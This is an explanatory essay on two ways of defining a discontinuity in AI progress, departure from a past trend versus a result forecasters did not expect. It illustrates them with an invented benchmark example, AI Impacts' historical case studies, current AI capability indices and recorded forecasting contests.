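# Surprise or trend: two definitions of a discontinuity in AI progress

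## Two ways to call a jump in AI capability discontinuous

In discussions of AI's future, a discontinuity is a sudden, large jump in what AI systems can do. The term appears mostly in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across roughly the whole range of intellectual work. Writers disagree about whether such a jump will happen on the way to AGI or soon after it. One way to judge whether an advance was discontinuous is to measure how far it departs from the past trend in some measurement, such as a test score or a record speed. Another is to compare it with what people had predicted. The two methods agree often enough that writers seldom say which they mean, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event.

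Much of the argument over discontinuity takes place in the takeoff debate, which concerns how abruptly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected foom, a very fast and local jump to superhuman AI, usually through AI that improves itself. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradual side, though he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the economy. His side holds the continuity view, that slightly weaker AI with nearly comparable effects will come before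 powerful AI. The question matters to both sides because the answer affects how much warning people will get and whether one project can pull far ahead of the rest. A gradual takeoff would leave time to test systems that fall just short of human ability and to win governments' support. After a jump, there may be no time between a warning shot and catastrophe, according to the list of worries in *takes on takeoff*. One project would also presumably reach the jump first, so *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of an effort to model the arguments about AI risk, assumes a single leading project in that case.

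### An invented metric and its forecasters

Suppose researchers keep a pool of 1,000 mathematics problems and count at the end of each year how many the best AI system can solve. The count was 100 at the end of 2020 and rose by 10 a year to 150 at the end of 2025. This count is a *metric*, a quantity that someone measures over time. The *trend* is the straight line through these six values, extended past 2025. It passes through 160 at the end of 2026 and 170 at the end of 2027.

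On 31 December 2025 a panel of people from the industry predicts the counts for those two dates. They know that chips are scarce and expect almost no progress in 2026. They also know that the leading developer will open a far larger data centre early in 2027. Their median for the end of 2026 is 152, with a 5% probability of 160 or more. Their median for the end of 2027 is 280, with a 45% probability of 290 or more. Each of these predictions is a *forecast*, a dated probability or median that someone records before the event. The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the event, so it is one year for the 2026 forecasts and two years for the 2027 forecasts.

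At the end of 2026 the best system solves 160 problems. This is exactly on the trend, but it surprises the industry panel, which had put the chance of a count that high at one in twenty. A year later the best system solves 290, which is 120 above the trend but about what the panel had expected.

The *deviation from trend* is how far a new value lies from the extended trend. People often state it in years of progress at the previous rate:

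deviation in years = (new value − value of the trend at that date) ÷ yearly rate of the trend

For 2026 this gives (160 − 160) ÷ 10, or zero. For 2027 it gives (290 − 170) ÷ 10, or 12 years, so the line would not have reached 290 until the end of 2039. *Surprise* is how improbable, or how early, a result was according to earlier forecasts. The simplest measure here is the probability that the panel gave to a count at least as high as the actual one, with a lower probability meaning a greater surprise. That probability was 5% for the 2026 count and 45% for the 2027 count.

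A second panel knows nothing about chips or data centres and forecasts by extending the line, so its medians are 160 for 2026 and 170 for 2027. It gives a 1% chance of a count of 290 or more in 2027.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the extended trend | 160 | 170 |
| Actual count | 160 | 290 |
| Deviation from trend | 0 years | 12 years |
| Industry panel: median forecast | 152 | 280 |
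| Industry panel: probability of a count this high or higher | 5% | 45% |
| Extrapolators: median forecast | 160 | 170 |
| Extrapolators: probability of a count this high or higher | 50% | 1% |

Each definition gives a test that needs a threshold. Under the *trend-based test*, an event is discontinuous if it deviates from the trend by more than some number of years. The example uses ten, which is also the lowest threshold in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of jumps in past technologies. Under the *expectation-based test*, an event is discontinuous if its surprise exceeds a threshold. In the example, that means any result to which the forecasters gave a probability below 10%. Two new values and two panels of forecasters then cover all four combinations of test outcomes.

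| | The forecasters expected it | The forecasters did not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| **On the trend** | 160 in 2026, for the extrapolators (50%). Continuous on both tests. | 160 in 2026, for the industry panel (5%). Discontinuous on the expectation-based test only. |
| **Off the trend** | 290 in 2027, for the industry panel (45%). Discontinuous on the trend-based test only. | 290 in 2027, for the extrapolators (1%). Discontinuous on both tests. |

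The extrapolators' forecasts help to explain why people confuse the two tests. Their median date for a count of 290 was the end of 2039. The count reached 290 twelve years before that, which is also exactly how far ahead of trend it was. For anyone who forecasts by extending the trend line, surprise in years and deviation from trend are the same number. The two numbers differ when forecasters know something that the line leaves out, as the industry panel did about the data centre, or when they distrust a trend that then continues, as the same panel did about 2026.

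The mixed cells have counterparts outside the example. People often underestimate AI progress that merely continues along its old exponential curve, which Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* calls "exponential blindness". Its example is a preprint that predicted a plateau in the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, released on the same day as two new models that kept to the curve. An advance that breaks from the trend but that an attentive observer could have expected is harder to document. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests the first intercontinental missiles. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, so anyone who watched both could plausibly have forecast a leap in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic once rockets had the range. Grace claims that someone could have made this forecast, but the expectation-based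 test depends on whether anyone did.

Whether a result is a surprise also depends on when the forecast was made. If the industry panel and the extrapolators forecast again in November 2027, when the data centre is running and early results are circulating, both will probably put the count near 290. The result would then be a great surprise relative to the extrapolators' December 2025 forecast, but not relative to the one they made a month before it happened. So the claim that "nobody expected it" is incomplete without a forecast horizon.

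### What the word does not mean

Neither test uses "discontinuous" in its mathematical sense. In mathematics, a function of time is continuous if its value changes by as little as one likes over a short enough interval, so that its graph has no gaps. By that standard, the invented metric is discontinuous at every increase, including those that built the trend, because a count of solved problems moves in whole numbers. Any record likewise jumps when someone breaks it. A quantity that rose a thousandfold in an afternoon would still be continuous if it passed through every value on the way.

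The mathematical sense therefore can't distinguish a jump from ordinary progress, and writers on takeoff mostly set it aside. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that one can model an AI system's capability as a continuous function even in a hard takeoff, which people call discontinuous. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump in capabilities, with improvement much faster than the previous trend would imply, and adds that this is "not necessarily a mathematical discontinuity".

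How fast AI improves is a separate question from whether its progress is discontinuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height. The post discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from doing 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing 100% in about three years. Even a rise that steep could happen without a jump.

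An intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the creation of still better AI, is hard to classify. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* grants that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. If the growth rate rose high enough and soon enough, though, it "would be much like a discontinuity from our perspective". The phrase "from our perspective" brings in an observer, but the definition on the same page doesn't mention one. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a metric substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating past progress.

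### The series or its observers

In the four-way table, whether a jump is a surprise seems to depend on who is forecasting, while whether it departs from trend depends only on the series. Asking a different panel moved the count of 160 from the left column to the right, with no change in the data. Its deviation from trend stayed at zero, and would have been zero even if nobody had made a forecast.

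But the trend depends on which curve someone chooses to fit to the data. The six values from 100 to 150 also fit an exponential that grows by about 8.4% a year and passes within three problems of every one of them. That curve reaches 290 early in 2034, so the count of 290 at the end of 2027 is about six years ahead of the trend instead of twelve. With a threshold of ten years, it is no longer discontinuous. AI Impacts says openly that it uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate.

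Someone also has to choose the metric. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's worry about this with an AI whose IQ triples every year while people can measure it only vaguely. Going from 5 to 15 produces a minor journal article, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate never changed on the right metric, which people identify only afterwards. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* makes a related point from the foom side. It says that straight lines often do continue for another year or two, but they don't show which height of the line corresponds to which outcome in the world, which is what people want to know.

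The trend-based test also depends on observers, but they choose a reasonable curve after the fact, and anyone can inspect it. The expectation-based test relies instead on a record of what particular people believed at the time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, draws nearly the same distinction between how technological progress happened and how well we would have predicted it. He found that the same method usually answers both questions, because describing a departure from a clear trend amounts to making a naive prediction and seeing it fail. AI Impacts put description first, partly because it does not require anyone to model a hypothetical forecaster. But Korzekwa's forecaster is imaginary and follows a rule, while the expectation-based test uses the recorded predictions of real forecasters, who may have followed no rule.

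Writers can switch between the two definitions within a page. An AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA illustrates continuous takeoff with OpenAI's language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each a significant improvement but "not completely surprising given the increase in scale". A few lines later, it describes discontinuous takeoff as involving sudden jumps that break from previous patterns. The textbook therefore uses surprise to define continuous takeoff and a break from the past trend to define discontinuous takeoff, and these definitions conflict in two cells of the table.

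The choice of definition matters for what each side of the takeoff debate has at stake. The industry panel had two years' warning of the count of 290 and could have used that time to prepare. But a rival developer still on the old line at 170 would have been twelve years behind at its old pace, whatever anyone had forecast. AI Impacts gives this kind of gap as its reason for caring about discontinuities, since it regards some large discontinuity as arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The count of 160 caught the industry panel unprepared, but the developer responsible for it was exactly on the old line.

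## The first view: a discontinuity is a departure from the past trend

The main advantage of the trend-based test is that anyone with the data can run it. To find out whether nuclear weapons were a discontinuity, a historian needs a record of how powerful explosives were before 1945, and can ignore what physicists or generals expected. The same test works for ships, bridges and superconductors, so researchers can count how often discontinuities happen across many technologies. The research group AI Impacts did this, mostly between 2015 and 2019, to get a baseline estimate of how likely a discontinuity in AI is, which evidence about AI itself could then raise or lower.

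### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The researchers started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists the sources, which included questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for readers and an image search for abrupt graphs. For each suggestion they looked for a metric with usable historical data, and they had many to choose from. A better cotton gin, for example, might increase the cotton that one worker cleans in a day, or it might mainly lower the price of clean cotton. They left out metrics that were sure to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household found the cheapest shop. They also excluded a metric's first rise from zero. In AI Impacts' example, going from no scooters of a new brand to one counts as infinitely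 many years of progress.

The researcher next calculates the past rate. For each data point, they decide whether the metric has so far grown linearly (by equal amounts a year) or exponentially (by equal percentages), and in which year the current period of growth began. The past rate is the average rate of growth between that year and the previous record. A data point with fewer than two before it has no trend to depart from, so it does not count as a discontinuity.

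In symbols, let x₀ be the value in the year t₀ when the period began, x₁ the last record before the new value, in year t₁, and x₂ the new value, in year t₂. For a linear trend:

past rate r = (x₁ − x₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)

jump in years = (x₂ − x₁) ÷ r − (t₂ − t₁)

For an exponential trend, logarithms replace the differences:

past growth rate g = ln(x₁ ÷ x₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)

jump in years = ln(x₂ ÷ x₁) ÷ g − (t₂ − t₁)

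In both cases, the calculation finds how long progress at the old rate would have taken to get from the last record to the new value, then subtracts the time that actually passed. Because the trend line always runs through the last record, the result is the deviation from trend in years, as in the example of the mathematics problems.

AI Impacts illustrates this with a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the metric had been growing exponentially by a third of a percent a year (2 units at 600), the same gain would be about 86 years of progress and the jump about 81.

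Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time, it does not count a discontinuity when a metric does not change for a century and then all of that century's expected progress comes in one step.

The George Washington Bridge in New York is an example of a departure from the past trend. Between 1826 and 1929, the record for the longest suspension bridge span rose from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year by Korzekwa's calculation. The new bridge opened in 1931 with a span of 1,067 metres, "virtually double" that of its largest predecessor according to ASCE's *George Washington Bridge*. The gain of 503 metres equals a little over 133 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the two years that had passed leaves a jump of about 132 years, which is also the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*. If the past trend is instead an exponential through the same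 two records, growing about 1.1% a year, the jump is 54 years.

Each jump also raises the average rate used to judge the next record. The average was about 12 feet a year up to 1929, but about 28 once the George Washington Bridge is counted. The Golden Gate Bridge, 699 feet longer and six years later, is 19 years ahead of trend at the higher rate and would have been about 50 years ahead at the lower one. AI Impacts also starts a new trend when growth seems to have moved to a faster mode, but only after two jumps in a row.

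### What the search found

Besides its ten-year threshold, AI Impacts has a hundred-year threshold for jumps it calls large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new value evidently departed from it. AI Impacts applied this approach to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large jumps | Robust jumps | Jumps both robust and large |
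|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

One event can cause jumps in several metrics, so ten events account for the 14 jumps that are both robust and large. These jumps vary widely in size. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message. The first intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead of its trend.

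About a third of the trends contained a large robust jump. AI Impacts regards its frequencies as a loose upper bound because the researchers picked trends they thought were likely to contain jumps, so a third may be too high as a base rate for AI. Jumps are also much rarer when counted by data point, since only about 1.4% of new records in a trend were large robust discontinuities. Those records accounted for 14% of the total progress, so they matter more to someone who cares about how far a technology moves than to someone who cares about how often it jumps.

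The researchers sorted their metrics by how close each one comes to a product's purpose. Sixteen of the 38 measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six came closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person can clean in a day, and accounted for two. These groups are small and varied, but they suggest that jumps are more common in a product's features than in how well it does its job. This is a reason for caution when a single AI benchmark jumps.

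Two of the case studies concern AI, and neither found a ten-year jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the ratings that the Swedish Chess Computer Association gives to programs after playing them against each other. The best program's Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses, grew almost in a straight line from 1984 to 2018. That period includes 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The one exception was a four-year jump in 2008, when the association moved some programs to faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

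AlexNet was a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other entry in the competition's first three years got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds a jump of three years if the error rate is extended as a straight line. But cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so a straight line is a poor guess. The jump is four years if the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line, and six if the reciprocal rises in one. The competition had run only twice before, so the past trend consists of one year's improvement, and no choice of curve makes it reliable. At most, the case shows that none of these plausible extrapolations gives a jump of close to ten years.

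### Why describe the past and leave the forecaster out

Korzekwa grants that simulating a past forecaster, rather than describing what happened, might give results more useful for predicting AI and would correct for cases in which drawing a line through the points is misleading. He still preferred description, and his reasons are the best defence of the trend-based test.

The most important advantage of this definition is that nobody has to model a hypothetical forecaster. He illustrates this with weapons research just before the invention of nuclear weapons. To say how surprising the bomb was, one would have to work out what a sensible person would have predicted if asked, which depends on what the person knew, whom they believed and how they reasoned. Two careful historians could model different forecasters and get different answers, and a third would have trouble checking either. With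 the descriptive method, they would disagree about which points belong to the trend and which curve runs through them, and they could record both in a spreadsheet.

His remaining reasons are practical. Other researchers can use a description to answer questions he did not have in mind, such as how much better a typical major advance is than the technology before it. Descriptions also make technologies easier to compare, because years of progress are a common unit for bridges and superconductors, while simulating a forecast means going into the details of each field. And a description is a natural starting point for later work on forecasting methods, whereas it is harder to get from a simulated forecast back to a description.

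The argument against hypothetical forecasters is strongest for old technologies. AI Impacts' list of record bridge spans includes one from 1430, and we are unlikely to find a dated prediction of it. For recent AI systems, where recorded forecasts exist, mainly his points about comparison and reuse still apply.

### Whether the jump is in the series

The choice of curve halved the jump in the invented metric, and in the history of ship size it determines whether most of the jumps exist. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the record tonnage and the record displacement (weight) of the Royal Navy's largest class of battleship from 1637 to 1876. It first treats each as growing linearly until about 1800 and exponentially afterwards, then tries a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates until it reaches infinity at a definite date. It also compares the *Great Eastern*, a civilian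 steamship of 1858 about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat, with the same curves, using the navy's trend as a stand-in for ships in general.

| | Linear, then exponential trend | Hyperbolic trend |
|---|---|---|
| Navy tonnage | 11 jumps of ten years or more, the largest 77 years | None; the largest is 9 years |
| Navy displacement | 6 jumps of more than ten years, the largest 59 years | None above ten years |
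| *Great Eastern*, tonnage | 416 years | 11 years |
| *Great Eastern*, displacement | 407 years | 13 years |

The hyperbola comes from the observation that one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a nearly straight line:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants that fit the line to the data. The line hits zero in about 1869, and at that point the formula predicts an infinitely large ship. This limits what the test can find, because a ship can't be further ahead of the trend than the number of years left until 1869. The *Great Eastern* came eleven years before that date, and its jump in tonnage is eleven years, the most that any ship of any size could have scored. So the hyperbola removes the jumps partly by making them impossible.

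That is a good reason to distrust it, and there are others. AI Impacts does not know why ship size would follow such a curve, finds exponentials much more common in technology, and notes that ships must have left the hyperbola before long. But someone in 1858 had only the earlier records, which the hyperbola fitted well. To reject it, that person would have had to rely on beliefs about how technology usually grows or how large a ship can be. AI Impacts acknowledges this by presenting the exponential reading as the one for people with "a strong prior" that trends are linear or exponential.

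Land speed records show the opposite pattern. Relative to one straight line through the whole history, they have no jump of more than ten years of progress. When the researchers split the history into several straight lines, they found four jumps of 12 to 25 years. The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of curve. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate study, puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead of trend based on its length, a tenth of the figure AI Impacts gets from its tonnage.

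AI Impacts' own wording also includes an observer, since it refers to what "one would have expected by extrapolation". This observer knows only the past values and always extends the line, so a formula can replace them with no loss. The label "robust" is harder to reduce to a formula. AI Impacts introduced it because many jumps were "ahead of a best guess trend, but unsurprising". If the past data are sparse or fit no curve well, a reasonable person would not be confident in any extrapolation and should not be surprised when the next point misses the line. For example, the series on book production has only one value every fifty or a hundred years, so its four jumps of more than a century are not very surprising.

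The robust label therefore depends on how surprised an observer ought to be, given only the data. It also does a lot of work, since it cuts the 88 jumps to 20. A researcher decided each case by judgment. One could turn the judgment into arithmetic by comparing the new value's distance from the trend with the distances of earlier values from it:

strength of departure = deviation of the new value ÷ typical deviation of earlier values

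A jump of twenty years would then count for little in a series whose values often miss the trend by fifteen years, but for a lot if they had never missed it by more than one. This formula doesn't include an observer, but a statistician would recognise it as a way to calculate how improbable the new value was for a forecaster who trusted the trend and its past errors. The trend-based test now includes a kind of surprise, but it is measured against a forecasting rule, and no real person need have been surprised.

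The best defence of the test is that it can involve choices, as long as people can fix them in advance and anyone can apply them. Most of AI Impacts' conventions meet this standard. It treats a trend as linear or exponential unless the trend is very clearly something else. It treats a trend that does not curve upwards as linear, and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases. Anyone who follows these conventions will find jumps in the navy's tonnage. Someone who prefers a hyperbola can rerun the calculation and show how the answer changes, as AI Impacts did.

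A stricter version of the rule would accept a jump only if it passes the threshold on every curve that fits the past reasonably well. The George Washington Bridge passes, at 132 years ahead on a line and 54 on an exponential. HMS *Warrior*, the iron-hulled battleship of 1860, fails because its tonnage is 77 years ahead on the exponential but only 9 on the hyperbola. The *Great Eastern* narrowly passes, at 11 years on the hyperbola. AI Impacts counts it among the ten events with robust large jumps, which makes sense only if one has already excluded the hyperbola.

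In practice AI Impacts met this standard only in part. Its methods varied over the years until it tried to make them consistent in 2019, and it relied on a researcher's judgement to apply the robust label. Its two accounts of the chess ratings also disagree. One has a jump of four years in 2008, while the other, written to illustrate the definition, has a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Neither jump is near the threshold, so the difference doesn't change the verdict, but the same organisation did get two results from what should be the same series. The reply does establish the weaker but still important point that a trend-based verdict depends on both a series and a rule, so two people who disagree can find the step where their analyses diverged.

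### Trend lines for current AI

Two metrics now serve the purpose for AI that tonnage served for ships. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that places the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers on one scale. Researchers can then estimate a model's score from whichever benchmarks it has taken. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than before. Its later estimate, from data to September 2026, is 14 points a year. The difference matters little for the test, since a rise of eight points is 6.4 months of progress at the first rate and 6.9 at the second. Whether the trend includes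 the slower years before April 2024 matters far more.

The other metric is the time horizon, measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It grows exponentially, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

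These past rates of the same metric can lead to different verdicts. Suppose that a new model's horizon is four times the previous record, which another model set 182 days earlier. That is two doublings, or 392 days of progress at 196 days per doubling, so the model is 210 days ahead of trend. At 131 days per doubling it is 80 days ahead, and at 89 it is four days behind. AI Impacts would choose a rate by deciding whether growth entered a faster mode in 2024, which is the same kind of decision as where to start a new line in the bridge data.

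None of these figures is close to ten years. At a doubling time of 89 days, a model would have to multiply the horizon by more than two trillion to be that far ahead, and on Epoch's index it would need a jump of at least 140 points. A threshold in years becomes harder to pass as the trend gets steeper, and AI Impacts chose ten years for a collection that includes cathedrals and warships. Almost no advance on these two metrics would pass a ten-year threshold, however abrupt the change might be for people living through it. People who apply the trend-based test to AI today therefore tend to measure leads in months. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a cybersecurity version of the index.

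One developer has built a trend test into its safety assessments. Anthropic, in its 2026 system card for the same model, looks for a change of slope, where AI Impacts looks for a jump in level. It built its own version of Epoch's index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and kept only the models that had raised Anthropic's best score. It then picked an earlier model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and compared the two:

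slope ratio = yearly rise after the breakpoint ÷ yearly rise before the breakpoint

A ratio of 1 means the trend has continued, and a ratio of 2 means the score now rises twice as fast. Anthropic repeated the calculation with three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on these results, gives the slopes for the lowest and highest ratios. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at the later Claude Opus 4.6.

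The early slopes are almost identical, so almost all of the spread comes from the late ones. Later breakpoints leave fewer models for fitting the second line, and the latest leaves little more than the new model itself. With so little data, we can't tell a single step up from the start of faster growth. AI Impacts waits for two jumps in a row before recognising a new trend, so this would not yet count as one. Anthropic also writes that it does not know whether the faster slope will continue.

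Anthropic's threshold is also narrower than a departure from trend. It requires that AI systems themselves have doubled the pace of progress, and a change in the trend does not show what caused it. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It has continued to ask this question about later models, and in July 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" either.

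Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the new model's score. It ran two checks on the rest of the method. First, it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. Second, it refitted the whole index for each past release date, using only the data available on that date. This shows whether an old model would have looked like a break when it came out, whereas a curve fitted later can make it look as though it had always been on trend.

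## The second view: a discontinuity is a result that forecasters did not expect

Anthropic refitted its index for past release dates because a curve drawn today can hide a break that people would have noticed at the time. A dated forecast avoids this problem because it stays the same whichever curve is later fitted to the scores. In 2021, a group of professional forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score 12.7% on a set of mathematics problems at the end of June 2022. The actual record on that day was 50.3%.

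People also prepare for what they expect. A government deciding how many safety testers to hire, or a school deciding which exams to keep, has to guess what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two. If the guess is right, they have time to prepare even for a steep rise, but if it is wrong, so are their plans, even when the new result lies on a line that somebody could have drawn. Someone who worries mainly about a lack of warning therefore has good reason to judge an advance by whether forecasters expected it.

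Forecasters can also use more than one curve. The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the 2021 predictions through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) describes how forecasters combine trend extrapolation with base rates, comparable cases, expert opinion and guesses about what might go differently. They can take a new data centre or a shortage of chips into account, as the industry panel does in the invented example.

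Forecasters can also predict results on a metric with little or no history. AI Impacts does not count a jump unless at least two data points come before it, and many AI benchmarks have fewer than that when a big result arrives. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that OpenAI's model o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to around 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. There was hardly a trend to depart from, but people could still have forecast the score.

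### Who defines a discontinuity this way

Few writers explicitly define a discontinuity by whether forecasters expected it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, came close when he described the technological singularity as a point beyond which our present models of the future fail. The usual argument is that people can't predict what a much cleverer mind will do, because they would have to be as clever themselves to predict it. Capability could rise along the same exponential for fifty years, and the singularity would still come when nobody could foresee its effects any more.

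Vinge's idea still differs somewhat from the expectation-based test. A forecaster who knows her models are about to fail can spread her probabilities over a very wide range, so almost no particular result will surprise her much. Because the test only picks out results she had thought unlikely, a period that everyone agreed was unpredictable might contain few discontinuities under the test, even though it would fit Vinge's description exactly.

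Most writers who mention surprise use it as evidence for some other claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade" and argues that this undermines the timelines on which institutions plan. That argument is about how much to trust forecasts, and it would hold even if every surprising result had been on trend. Steinhardt also asked whether progress had been surprising, to find out how good the forecasts were.

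### Three measures of surprise

The invented example measured surprise by the probability that forecasters gave to a result at least as high as the actual one. Small probabilities are hard to compare by eye, so information theory puts them on a logarithmic scale. If p is the probability,

surprise in bits = −log₂ p

A result with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives an example. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, as early as July 2025, when it did. Since −log₂ 0.023 is about 5.4, this result should have surprised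 them a little more than a fair coin landing heads five times in a row.

This number only registers results that were higher than expected. If a score falls far below the forecast, the probability of a score at least that high is close to 100% and the surprise is close to zero bits, although the forecasters were badly wrong. The percentile of the outcome avoids this problem:

percentile = 100 × the probability that the forecast gave to a lower result

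A result near the 50th percentile of the forecast distribution is unsurprising, and one near the 1st or the 99th is very surprising. Forecasting platforms often publish only a few points of the distribution, so one has to interpolate between them. One example is the 2021 question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts. The final crowd forecast gave a 25% chance of a score below 92.87% and a 50% chance of a score below 95.05%. The result was 94.8%, which interpolation puts at 25 + 25 × (94.8 − 92.87) ÷ (95.05 − 92.87), or about the 47th percentile.

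For planning, the most useful measure is often how early the result came:

years early = median forecast date − actual date

In 2021, forecasters predicted the best score on the same benchmark, MATH, for four successive Junes. Their median passed 50% only for June 2025, but the record reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, about three years early. Median scores can be converted to a date this way because a record never falls. Measuring surprise in years ignores how sure the forecasters were. If two forecasters both give a median date of 2035, one with a range of two years and the other with a range of thirty, a result in 2030 is five years early for both but would shock only the first.

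### What a usable baseline needs

All three measures require a forecast that somebody wrote down beforehand. Steinhardt believed that the typical machine learning researcher would have underestimated progress on MATH even more than his paid forecasters did, but he had no advance predictions to prove it. A year later he compared formal forecasts by AI experts with those of superforecasters, and the experts did better. In *AI forecasting two years in* he attributed the difference from his earlier impression of experts partly to selection and partly to effort, because that impression came from "informal hallway conversations".

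A baseline also needs a stated forecast horizon. The result at the 47th percentile makes the Metaculus users look very accurate, but they could revise their forecasts until the question closed on 1 January 2025, the day it resolved. The 2021 forecasters' median for June 2025 was only a little above 50%, and the record was already more than 40 points higher six months before that date.

How surprising a result is depends on who made the forecast as much as on when they made it. AI domain experts gave the Olympiad result an 8.6% chance, nearly four times the superforecasters' figure, so the result was 3.5 bits of surprise for the experts and 5.4 for the superforecasters. A group can also be too small to represent its profession. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* warns that the same tournament had few AI domain experts, and reports the views of all experts beside theirs.

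The question also needs a rule for what counts as the result, and small details of that rule can reverse the conclusion. Google's researchers published the 50.3% score on the day the 2022 forecasts resolved, which Steinhardt was told was a coincidence. If they had waited a day, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. In 2023 a reader asked him whether a later score of 84.3% should count, since the system had used a program to do its calculations. Another reader replied that the rules had excluded calculators since early 2022, because a calculator reduces many contest problems to writing a short script. The best score that met the rules at the June deadline was 69.6%.

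Some public records of predictions meet these conditions but still can't be used to measure surprise. State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The grades alone don't show whether a miss was a surprise, because it would be one if the writers had been 90% sure of the prediction but not if they had been 30% sure. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* made a similar complaint about a question that asked what percentage of a panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030, arguing that the answers are not probabilities.

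### The record on AI

In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested recognising actions in video and classifying images altered to fool the system. For June 2022, forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tail of the forecast distributions. Progress on video was somewhat faster than they predicted, and progress on altered images was somewhat slower.

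The tails may have been too thin because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, commented that the MATH score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety, which used software without this limit, to forecast MATH for 2026. The score of 50.3% came four years before that date and was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast.

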